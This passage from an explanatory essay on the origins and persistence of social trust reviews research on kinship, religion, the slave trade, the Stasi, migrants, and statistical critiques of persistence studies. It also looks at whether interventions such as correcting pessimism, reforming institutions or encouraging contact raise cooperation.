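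Like the closed groups that Greif and Yamagishi described, an extended family can cooperate closely while avoiding outsiders. In *Kinship Systems, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Culture*, Enke (2018) studied whether people whose ancestors had tightly knit families trust strangers less today.

Enke measured kinship tightness from records of 1,311 pre-industrial peoples. A people scores higher if it had:

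- extended families, and couples who lived with parents after marrying;
- cousin marriage and polygamy;
- lineages, and clans concentrated in one place.

Cousin marriage counts because it renews ties between the same families instead of connecting them to new ones. Enke then matched these peoples to their descendants in modern surveys.

In countries with tighter traditional kinship, people trust their neighbours more but strangers and foreigners less. Firms there give more management jobs to relatives, and students there contributed less in the 16-city public goods experiment. Tight kinship therefore seems to concentrate cooperation within the group and may not reduce the total amount. A similar pattern of trust appears among ethnic groups within the same country, so differences between national governments cannot fully explain it.

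Causation could still run the other way, since people may rely on relatives because no state protects them. To check this, Enke used a measure of how developed each people's political institutions had been, which predicted modern trust and cooperation only weakly. But the measure is rough, and Enke makes no claim about causes, noting that religion, morality and government may all have shaped families in turn.

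If tight kinship discourages dealings with strangers, it should have become a greater handicap once prosperity depended on such dealings. Enke found that for a long time kinship tightness had almost no relationship with population density, which researchers often use to measure development in periods before modern statistics. From the start of the Industrial Revolution, places with tighter kinship had clearly lower density. This fits the theory, although much else changed at the same time.

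In 2019 Jonathan Schulz, Joseph Henrich and two colleagues argued that kinship became looser in some places than in others because the medieval Western Church, which became the Roman Catholic Church, broke up Europe's kin groups. It forbade people to marry their cousins, so they had to look for partners outside the family. Over many generations this left small households whose members had to rely on people who were not relatives. The researchers tested the idea on 24 psychological measures and found support for it across countries, among European regions and among individuals from different cultural backgrounds.

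The Eastern Church also banned cousin marriage but enforced the ban less strictly. As the theory predicts, exposure to it is associated with a smaller increase in cooperation in the climate game. However, many countries with an Eastern Christian past later spent decades under communism, and *Determinants of generalized trust* (Bjørnskov, 2006) found that people in post-communist countries are less trusting than others. Both churches also taught that moral rules apply to everyone, which could have encouraged cooperation with strangers even if the marriage rules had no effect.

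### Can a single episode affect trust for centuries?

Churches and family systems change slowly, but a sudden shock could also push a society across the threshold. The best-known example is the slave trade. From the sixteenth century, Europeans on the West African coast captured people in raids or bought captives taken in African wars. Later, some Africans sold travellers, neighbours and even relatives. People who trusted the wrong person could be enslaved. Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon argued in 2011 that this taught people to distrust each other, and that their descendants still do.

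Nunn and Wantchekon combined records of how many slaves came from each ethnic group with survey answers from more than 17,000 people in Africa. People whose ancestors had suffered the most raids trusted their neighbours, their own ethnic group and even their relatives less. They attribute most of this to inherited norms and beliefs, and less to worse institutions.

Slave traders may have found more captives where people already fought and distrusted each other, so the trade may not have caused the distrust seen today. Nunn and Wantchekon therefore looked at distance from the coast, which affected how easily traders could reach a group whether or not its members trusted each other. Africans farther from the Atlantic coast, whose ancestors were safer from the trade, are more trusting today. Elsewhere in the world, trust does not rise with distance from the coast. This weakens the objection,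 but coastal Africa may also have had more contact with colonial governments and foreign merchants, and either could have affected trust.

Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales looked for a beneficial shock in Italy. The north and south differ in many ways besides the medieval history that Putnam emphasized, so the economists compared cities within the north and centre, only some of which had been self-governing "free cities" in the Middle Ages.

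In northern Italy, former free cities have 17 per cent more non-profit associations than similar cities. Their inhabitants also vote more and give more blood, and the effect is larger where independence lasted longer. The researchers suggest that self-government taught citizens to believe they could get things done. Ten-year-olds in former free cities hold this belief more strongly than other Italian children their age.

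This is a much closer comparison than Putnam's, but the cities did not become free at random. Those that won independence may already have been richer or better organized, and freedom may also have encouraged business and education. Associations are also an imperfect measure of trust, as the experiments with northern and southern Italians suggested.

The East German secret police, the Stasi, had an effect much more quickly. By 1989 it had more than 90,000 staff and 170,000 informers, so people had to be careful what they said to neighbours and colleagues. Two decades after the Berlin Wall fell, Marcus Jacob and Marcel Tyrell found that people in regions where the Stasi had been most active voted less, joined fewer associations and were less likely to donate organs. Many of these people had lived under surveillance themselves, so inheritance across many generations doesn't explain the difference.

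### Do climate, disease and ancestry matter?

Disease may discourage trust because strangers can bring infections. According to the "parasite-stress" theory, people in places with more disease learned to keep to their own group. Disease has the strongest relationship with cooperation in the table at the start of this section, but it is most common in poor tropical countries, so its effect is hard to separate from those of poverty and weak government.

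Unreliable weather may have increased trust. The economist Ruben Durante found that people are more trusting today in European regions where the climate varied more between 1500 and 1750. Farmers there had more reason to store food together and to trade with regions whose harvests failed in different years.

Andre and colleagues also estimated how long ago the populations of different countries separated, using genetic and language differences. When this "ancestral distance" was one standard deviation larger, the gap between two countries' cooperation rates was 2.5 points larger on average, after adjusting for the geographical distance between them.

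Populations that separated earlier have had more time to develop different languages, religions and customs, as well as different genes, so this does not show that genes cause the differences. Linguistic distance alone predicted a gap of 2.1 points, similar to the 2.0 and 2.7 points predicted by the two genetic measures.

### Do inequality and ethnic diversity reduce trust?

Large gaps between rich and poor may reduce trust by making people feel that they have little in common or that others got ahead unfairly. Ethnic diversity may reduce it if people mainly trust members of their own group. Bjørnskov found that trust tends to be lower in countries with larger income gaps and in those with more ethnic diversity.

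Robbins's data show whether trust also changes when a country becomes more unequal or more diverse. The table gives the estimated change in generalized trust in percentage points, with an approximate 95 per cent range in brackets. Inequality is measured on the Gini scale, from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 100 (one person has all the income). Homogeneity is the average of the population shares of the largest ethnic and linguistic groups.

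| | All countries and years together | Changes within countries |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality 10 points higher | −2.1 (−3.7 to −0.5) | 0.1 (−4.0 to 4.2) |
| Homogeneity 10 points higher | −0.3 (−1.1 to 0.5) | −0.5 (−4.0 to 3.0) |

More unequal countries have lower trust, but Robbins found no sign that trust falls when a country's inequality rises. Something else about unequal countries may explain their low trust, or distrust may increase inequality by making voters less willing to support redistribution. But the range for changes within countries is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one in the first column, so inequality could still reduce trust.

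Neither column shows an effect of ethnic diversity, which seems to contradict Bjørnskov, but the method may explain the difference. Robbins's model adjusts for trust levels in the previous survey, so it would miss much of any long-standing effect already present then. Ethnic composition also changes slowly, so changes within a country over a few decades provide little evidence of its effect.

### Do migrants bring trust with them?

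Researchers can separate inherited attitudes from the effects of present surroundings by studying the descendants of migrants. Americans whose grandparents came from Sweden and those whose grandparents came from Italy all live under American laws and courts. If people of Swedish descent are consistently more trusting than people of Italian descent with similar education and income, American institutions cannot explain the difference.

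In 2010, Algan and Cahuc used this method on survey answers from Americans with ancestors in 24 countries. Those whose families came from high-trust countries tended to be more trusting. Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel had earlier found a similar pattern in the behaviour of United Nations diplomats in New York, who did not have to pay parking fines. Diplomats from low-trust countries often parked illegally, while Scandinavians generally obeyed the rules.

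Algan and Cahuc also compared descendants of people who had left the same country at different times. Americans whose Swedish ancestors arrived later inherited more trust than those whose ancestors arrived earlier. The reverse was true for most of continental Europe, and the decline was greatest among families from eastern Europe and the Mediterranean. Algan and Cahuc suggest that the world wars may be responsible, since Sweden escaped the worst of them. If they are right, some of the trust people inherit comes from events only a few generations ago.

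Enke used the same approach to study kinship. Among children of migrants in the same European country, those whose ancestors came from societies with tight kinship trusted people in general less. In the climate game, Andre and colleagues compared migrant groups living in the same country. When the ancestral distance between two groups' countries of origin was one standard deviation larger, the gap between their cooperation rates was 1.5 points larger. The corresponding increase between countries was 2.5 points. We would expect a smaller increase among migrants in the same country if present surroundings matter too. The estimate for migrants is rough, though, because some groups included only five people.

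Inherited attitudes also fade. In European surveys, migrants' trust is related to the level of trust in the country they left, but their children's trust is more closely related to the level in the country where the children live. Italians who move from the south to the north gradually become more civic-minded.

These comparisons can mislead because people who emigrate may not be typical of their country, and because some groups face more discrimination or live in poorer neighbourhoods than others, which could lower their trust whatever their parents taught them. The comparisons also cannot show what originally caused an attitude. A family from southern Italy could carry its distrust abroad whether the cause was Norman rule, family structure or a recent war.

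### Are neighbouring societies separate cases?

Most of these studies treat each country or region as a separate piece of evidence. But neighbours resemble each other because they share a climate, trade with each other and copy each other's customs.

Suppose 40 countries form four blocks of ten neighbours, and the countries within each block are identical. Two of the blocks had some medieval custom, and two have high trust today. If the custom has nothing to do with trust, there is a one-in-six chance that the two blocks that had the custom are also the two with high trust. A test that treats all 40 countries as independent would give a chance of about one in 138 billion.

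The economist Morgan Kelly argued in 2019 that this problem affects much of the research on "persistence", which links conditions today to the distant past of the same places. Kelly's *The Standard Errors of Persistence* compared 27 such studies with random patterns on a map. Kelly's later paper, *Understanding Persistence*, applied three basic checks for geographical trends to 25 studies, and the estimated effects typically fell by more than half.

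Conley and Kelly (2024), in a paper also called *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, illustrate the problem with 250 imaginary towns. Each town had two unrelated characteristics that varied gradually across the map. An ordinary statistical test should have found a relationship in about 5 per cent of trials, but it found one in 38 per cent.

They then re-examined one leading result from each of 30 studies. When they adjusted for broad geographical patterns, such as differences between world regions, about a third of the results lost statistical significance. They also used a stricter method, which removes gradual patterns across the map in more detail and then treats a few large areas, usually four, as the independent cases. With this method, only two of the 30 results remained significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

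Four of the results concern trust or kinship. Three come from the work of Nunn and Wantchekon, Schulz and colleagues, and Enke. The fourth is from a study of folklore by Stelios Michalopoulos and Melanie Meng Xue, who found a link between trust and traditional tales about the punishment of tricksters. The table shows the p-value for each result, meaning the chance of finding a relationship at least this strong if none existed:

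| Relationship | Original method | With simple geographical controls | With the stricter method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slave exports and trust in neighbours | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.58 |
| Kinship tightness and individualism | below 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| Malaria and kinship tightness | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.38 |
| Punishment of tricksters in folklore and trust | 0.004 | below 0.001 | 0.03 |

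The result for the slave trade survived the simple controls but not the stricter method. Geography may not fully explain why, because Conley and Kelly also added controls for three ethnic regions, corresponding roughly to western Nigeria's main cities. Neither kinship result tests whether tight kinship reduces trust, since one concerns individualism and the other a possible cause of tight kinship. But geography probably makes that hard to test too. In the data from Schulz and colleagues, world region and latitude alone account for 65 per cent of the variation in kinship, so there are few comparisons between countries that are otherwise alike.

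A result that is no longer statistically significant may still be true, because treating the world as four cases makes real effects hard to detect. Conley and Kelly stress that they have not disproved any of the studies. They write that the past may matter enormously or hardly at all, and that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand".

The main reply came from Hans-Joachim Voth, who co-wrote two of the 30 studies. In *Persistence* (Voth 2020), he accepts that researchers often credit the wrong cause or try different analyses until one gives a significant result. But he questions whether the early critiques are valid and concludes that persistence is real. His reply predates the stricter method, so it does not address the latest version of the criticism.

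Defenders can also point to closer comparisons, such as the one between free cities and others within northern Italy. Studies of migrants answer the objection less well than they seem to, because they hold present surroundings constant but the migrants' countries of origin are still neighbours with much in common. If Swedish, Norwegian and Danish Americans are all trusting, that may be closer to one independent case than to three.

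Some of the disagreement arises because researchers are addressing different claims. What We Owe the Future's *Persistence a critical review* (2023) separates three questions: whether historical differences last for generations, whether researchers can identify what caused them, and whether culture passes them on. The migrant studies are fairly good evidence that families pass on some of their trust, at least for a generation or two. There is much weaker evidence that any particular medieval or colonial cause created the differences. Voth thinks researchers should now concentrate on how persistence works and when it breaks down.

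## Can a society's level of trust change?

In surveys, 46 per cent of Americans in 1972 and 47 per cent of Danes in 1979 said that most people can be trusted. By 2009 the Danish figure had risen to 79 per cent, while the American figure had fallen to about a third. Trust can therefore change a great deal within a lifetime, even if families pass on some of it.

### How has trust changed since the 1960s?

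Kenworthy (2025), in *Trust*, shows that American trust fell sharply between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s and has fallen slowly since then. Part of the sharp fall is probably because the survey question changed. Surveys up to 1964 asked for a yes or no answer to whether most people can be trusted. Later ones offered "you can't be too careful" as the alternative, which makes a distrustful answer easier to choose. But Putnam compared surveys that offered both alternatives and still found a fall, from 58 per cent in 1960 to 37 per cent in 1993. In 2023–24 the Pew Research Center put trust at 34 per cent, the same as in 2018, so the fall may have stopped.

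Kenworthy compares this decline with other changes in American life:

| What changed | Correlation with trust over time | Does the timing fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the federal government | 0.85 | Yes, both fell sharply in the 1960s and 1970s |
| Membership of civic associations | 0.80 | Yes, it peaked in the mid-1960s |
| Homicide rate | 0.15 | Only at first: crime has fallen a lot since the early 1990s, but trust has not recovered |
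| Young adults with four years of college | −0.75 | No, trust fell at every level of education |
| Share of the population born abroad | −0.93 | No, trust fell fastest while this share was still low |

These correlations prove little, as the last row shows, because any two things that mostly move in one direction over 50 years will be strongly correlated. Trust in government fits best, and the Vietnam War and Watergate could explain why it collapsed. But people may have lost faith in politicians and in each other for the same reasons. Rising inequality is unlikely to have caused the original fall in trust because it began later.

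Trends in trust differ in other countries. In Mexico, the share of people who trust others fell from about a third in 1990 to about a tenth in 2018. In China, it was already about 60 per cent in 1990 and has changed little since. Trust has stayed very high in Sweden despite a large inflow of immigrants, but it has risen more in Denmark, which admitted far fewer.

In 2014, Kim Mannemar Sønderskov and Peter Thisted Dinesen attributed the Danish increase to more trusting younger generations, better education and growing confidence in state institutions. In a later study, they followed individual Danes over several years. People who gained confidence in institutions tended to become more trusting of others afterwards, but there was little sign of the reverse. This is better evidence than a comparison between countries, though something else in people's lives could have changed both attitudes.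 The rise seems to have ended, with the most recent Danish figure at about 74 per cent.

### Did Americans also become less cooperative?

Cooperation between strangers in American experiments rose slightly from 1956 to 2017, even though Americans' trust fell. Mingliang Yuan and colleagues found this in 2022 by pooling 511 studies in which more than 63,000 people played prisoner's dilemmas, public goods games and similar games. They were checking whether cooperation had fallen along with trust, as it should have if people cooperate when they expect others to.

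One possible explanation, suggested by Yuan and colleagues, is that Americans became more pessimistic about each other without good reason. The researchers also found that cooperation was higher some years after increases in wealth, city living and the number of people living alone. People who live alone in a city have to deal with strangers more often, so they may learn to cooperate with them whatever they think of people in general.

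People may also picture different strangers in the surveys than in the games. Most players were college students, who probably assumed that the other players were students too. Survey respondents asked about "most people" may think of politicians or criminals in the news. If the survey question partly measures how people feel about the state of their country, that would explain why trust in other people closely matches trust in the government.

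Experimenters used different games and payments in the 1950s than in the 2010s, and statistical adjustments may not remove all the effects of these changes. Yuan and colleagues also had no data on how much the players trusted strangers. Their results are good evidence that cooperation did not collapse, but weaker evidence that it rose.

A fall in surveyed trust may do less damage than it seems to. Kenworthy argues that economic cooperation in rich democracies depends more on incentives than on trust. Among these countries, the correlation between trust and economic growth from 1979 to 2019 was only 0.10, after adjusting for how rich they were at the start.

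### Does correcting pessimism increase cooperation?

If people cooperate less because they underestimate each other, correcting that belief should help. *Homo cooperans* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the climate game with more than 101,000 people. Just before they chose, a random half learned that most of the world's population sees climate change as a serious problem, and they cooperated more than the rest.

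*Around the world, the willingness to contribute to the common good is high* (2026), from SAFE, the research institute where Andre works, describes the increase in cooperation as modest. The test took place within a single interview, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasted even a day. Participants also didn't learn how many people actually cooperated, and had to infer it from what they had heard about other people's concern for the climate.

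Even fully correcting people's guesses might have changed few decisions. Cooperating costs $30 and produces the donation only if the other person cooperates too. Someone who expects 47 per cent of people to cooperate, the average guess worldwide, should cooperate if the donation is worth at least $64 to them. If they expect 69 per cent, the true figure, that threshold falls to about $43. So the correction would change decisions only for people who value the donation at between $43 and $64.

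People may not be as wrong about each other as these figures suggest. Each participant had a very small chance of being paid, so cooperating cost almost nothing on average. Participants who imagined giving up a real $30 when they guessed what others would do might have been right to expect less cooperation. Participants also guessed after making their own choice, and some may have adjusted their guess to justify that choice.

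In an American experiment by the same research team, people divided $450 between themselves and a climate charity. They thought 61 per cent of Americans wanted their fellow citizens to try to fight climate change, but the true figure was 79 per cent. According to The Nation (2025), those who learned this gave the charity $16 more on average, or about 3.5 per cent of the $450.

Heuser (2026), in *Überall gute Menschen*, concludes from the global study that telling people how cooperative others are would make sense. Two other 2026 studies give reason to doubt this would achieve much. Milligan (2026), in *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action*, reports five surveys of more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States. In one of them, 37 per cent said they were willing to donate 1 per cent of their household income to the environmental charity WWF, but only 4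 per cent did so when they had the chance.

Participants tended to underestimate how many others supported climate action. But the University of Erfurt's *New study on climate action published* notes that they sometimes overestimated how many were taking action, so learning the truth about other people's behaviour can be discouraging. In two of the surveys, some participants learned that 68 per cent of people were willing to contribute, and others that only 4 per cent had donated. Correcting people's beliefs made more of them say they would donate, but had no clear effect on how many did.

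These surveys could easily have missed a small effect. If 4 per cent of people donate anyway, researchers would need about 13,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting an increase to 5 per cent. That is far more than took part in all five surveys combined.

The second study, described in the University of Exeter's *Learning about public consensus on climate change does little to boost people's support for action* (2026), is more informative about how long such effects last. People who learned how many others supported climate policies continued to believe that support was high, and they also raised their estimates for policies the researchers hadn't mentioned. But this had little effect on their own support or behaviour.

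Climate surveys are an imperfect test of whether expectations sustain cooperation, because a donation to WWF does the same good whether or not anyone else donates. A donor therefore has less reason than a player in the climate game to care what others do. Kim, Putterman and Zhang (2019), in *Trust, Beliefs and Cooperation*, tested expectations within a group in an experiment where people first played a trust game, then decided how much to contribute to a group. Those who learned that their group members had been trusting or trustworthy in the trust game expected more cooperation from them in the group decision.

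### Can better institutions build trust?

In the model of two societies, a court lowers the share of reciprocators needed for cooperation to spread. Some experimental evidence suggests that institutions can affect trust in this way, but most of it covers only some of the steps from better government to trust in strangers.

In 2009 Bo Rothstein and Daniel Eek asked students in Sweden and Romania to imagine dealing with officials in an unfamiliar country. When the students read about an official taking a bribe, they expected to trust both the authorities and other people in that country less. This supports the idea that people judge a society by its officials. But the students only imagined the encounter, and the experiment could not show whether ending corruption would restore lost trust.

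Attempts to improve real institutions have had mixed results. In 2021 Graeme Blair and colleagues reported coordinated experiments in six countries, including Brazil, Pakistan and Uganda. Police forces introduced community policing, such as foot patrols and local meetings, in randomly chosen areas. Community policing neither reduced crime nor made people trust the police more, perhaps because many of the forces lacked the resources to do it properly. Since it didn't increase trust in the police, it probably didn't make people trust strangers more either.

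A programme in Liberia had more lasting effects. It taught people in randomly chosen communities to negotiate and mediate disputes, often over land. Christopher Blattman, Alexandra Hartman and Robert Blair found less violence over disputes after one year, and some benefits remained after three. The programme made local agreements more secure where courts were weak. It is less clear whether it changed how people treated outsiders.

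### Do contact and conflict change whom people trust?

In *Human cooperation is strong among individuals but fragile between groups*, Van Lange and Bergmann (2026) argue that people often begin with an intuitive mistrust of other groups and so favour their own. This gives the other group real evidence that it can't trust them. Friendly contact could interrupt this process by giving people better evidence about each other.

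Salma Mousa tested whether contact builds trust between groups in amateur football leagues in northern Iraq for Christians who had fled the Islamic State. Each team received extra players, who were Muslim on some teams and Christian on others. Mousa reported in 2020 that Christians with Muslim teammates were more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to receive a sportsmanship award, and to be training with Muslims six months later. Contact had much less effect outside football, on whether they went to a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul or attended a mixed social event.

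War can increase cooperation within a group while reducing trust in people outside it. In 2016 Michal Bauer and colleagues reviewed nearly 20 studies with data from more than 40 countries. People who had experienced more wartime violence tended to take part in more community groups and to cooperate more with their neighbours, often years after the war. But Dominic Rohner, Mathias Thoenig and Fabrizio Zilibotti found that in Ugandan districts with more fighting after 2001, people later trusted others less and identified more strongly with their ethnic group. They separated the effect of the fighting from that of existing distrust by using changes in the conflict that began outside these districts.

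These findings suggest that not all cooperation is good for society. Heuser asked Armin Falk, one of the researchers behind the climate game, whether people might use the same willingness to cooperate to keep foreigners out. Falk agreed that they might, but said that countries with more cooperation also have more people who give blood, volunteer and help strangers.

Institutions that turn people against each other can affect trust for longer, as the Stasi did, than a football league does. Anyone could be a Stasi informer, whereas the league gave its players good experiences with one group in one setting.

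### Do small changes fade?

In the threshold model, a small increase in cooperation should fade unless it takes the population past the threshold, though this may take a long time. Suppose that 40 per cent of people reciprocate and the threshold is 50 per cent. If a campaign raises the share to 45 per cent, the share falls back to 40 per cent after 1.4 units of time. Without the campaign, it would have fallen to 31 per cent by then. The campaign's effect would seem to have grown from 5 percentage points to 9, even though reciprocity is dying out in both cases. A campaign that raised the share to 55 per cent would take the population past the threshold, and reciprocity would continue to spread after the campaign ended.

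An effect that lasts for months therefore does not show that a community has passed a threshold. Researchers would need to know whether trust keeps rising without further help, and neither the six months in Iraq nor the three years in Liberia can show that.

Higher expectations may also fade because people don't fully match each other's contributions. Urs Fischbacher and Simon Gächter found that cooperation in repeated public goods games declines because many people want to give a little less than others do. If everyone gives 20 tokens at first and then 80 per cent of what the others gave in the previous round, contributions fall to about 6.6 tokens after five more rounds. A campaign that raised the starting contribution would only delay the decline, because no starting level is high enough for cooperation to sustain itself. For higher expectations to last, something else has to make cooperation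 worthwhile, such as repeated dealings, reputation or a court.

Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand showed in 2016 that experience with such incentives can affect how people behave when the incentives are absent. Some people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a seven-in-eight chance of another round, and others with a one-in-eight chance. Everyone then played one-shot games with strangers. Those who had played the longer games, where cooperation was worthwhile, were more generous and trusting in the one-shot games. This shows how a habit of cooperation could begin, but the experiment took place in a single session, so it doesn't show how long the habit would last.

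In 2018, Damon Centola and colleagues tested more directly how large a minority must be to change what a group does. Groups of about 20 to 30 people first settled on a name for a face in a photograph. The researchers then added members who always used a different name. When these members made up about a quarter of the group, the others usually switched, but smaller minorities failed to change the name. Agreeing on a name is much easier than cooperating, however, because nobody can gain by using a different name from everyone else.

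No experiment seems to have tested whether trust has a threshold in real communities. Denmark and the United States had almost the same level of trust in the 1970s and then moved apart, which fits the model. But steady improvements in Danish institutions and a loss of confidence in American ones could have produced the same result without a threshold. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to raise trust by different amounts in many similar communities, stop intervening, and see whether the small increases faded while the large ones continued to grow.
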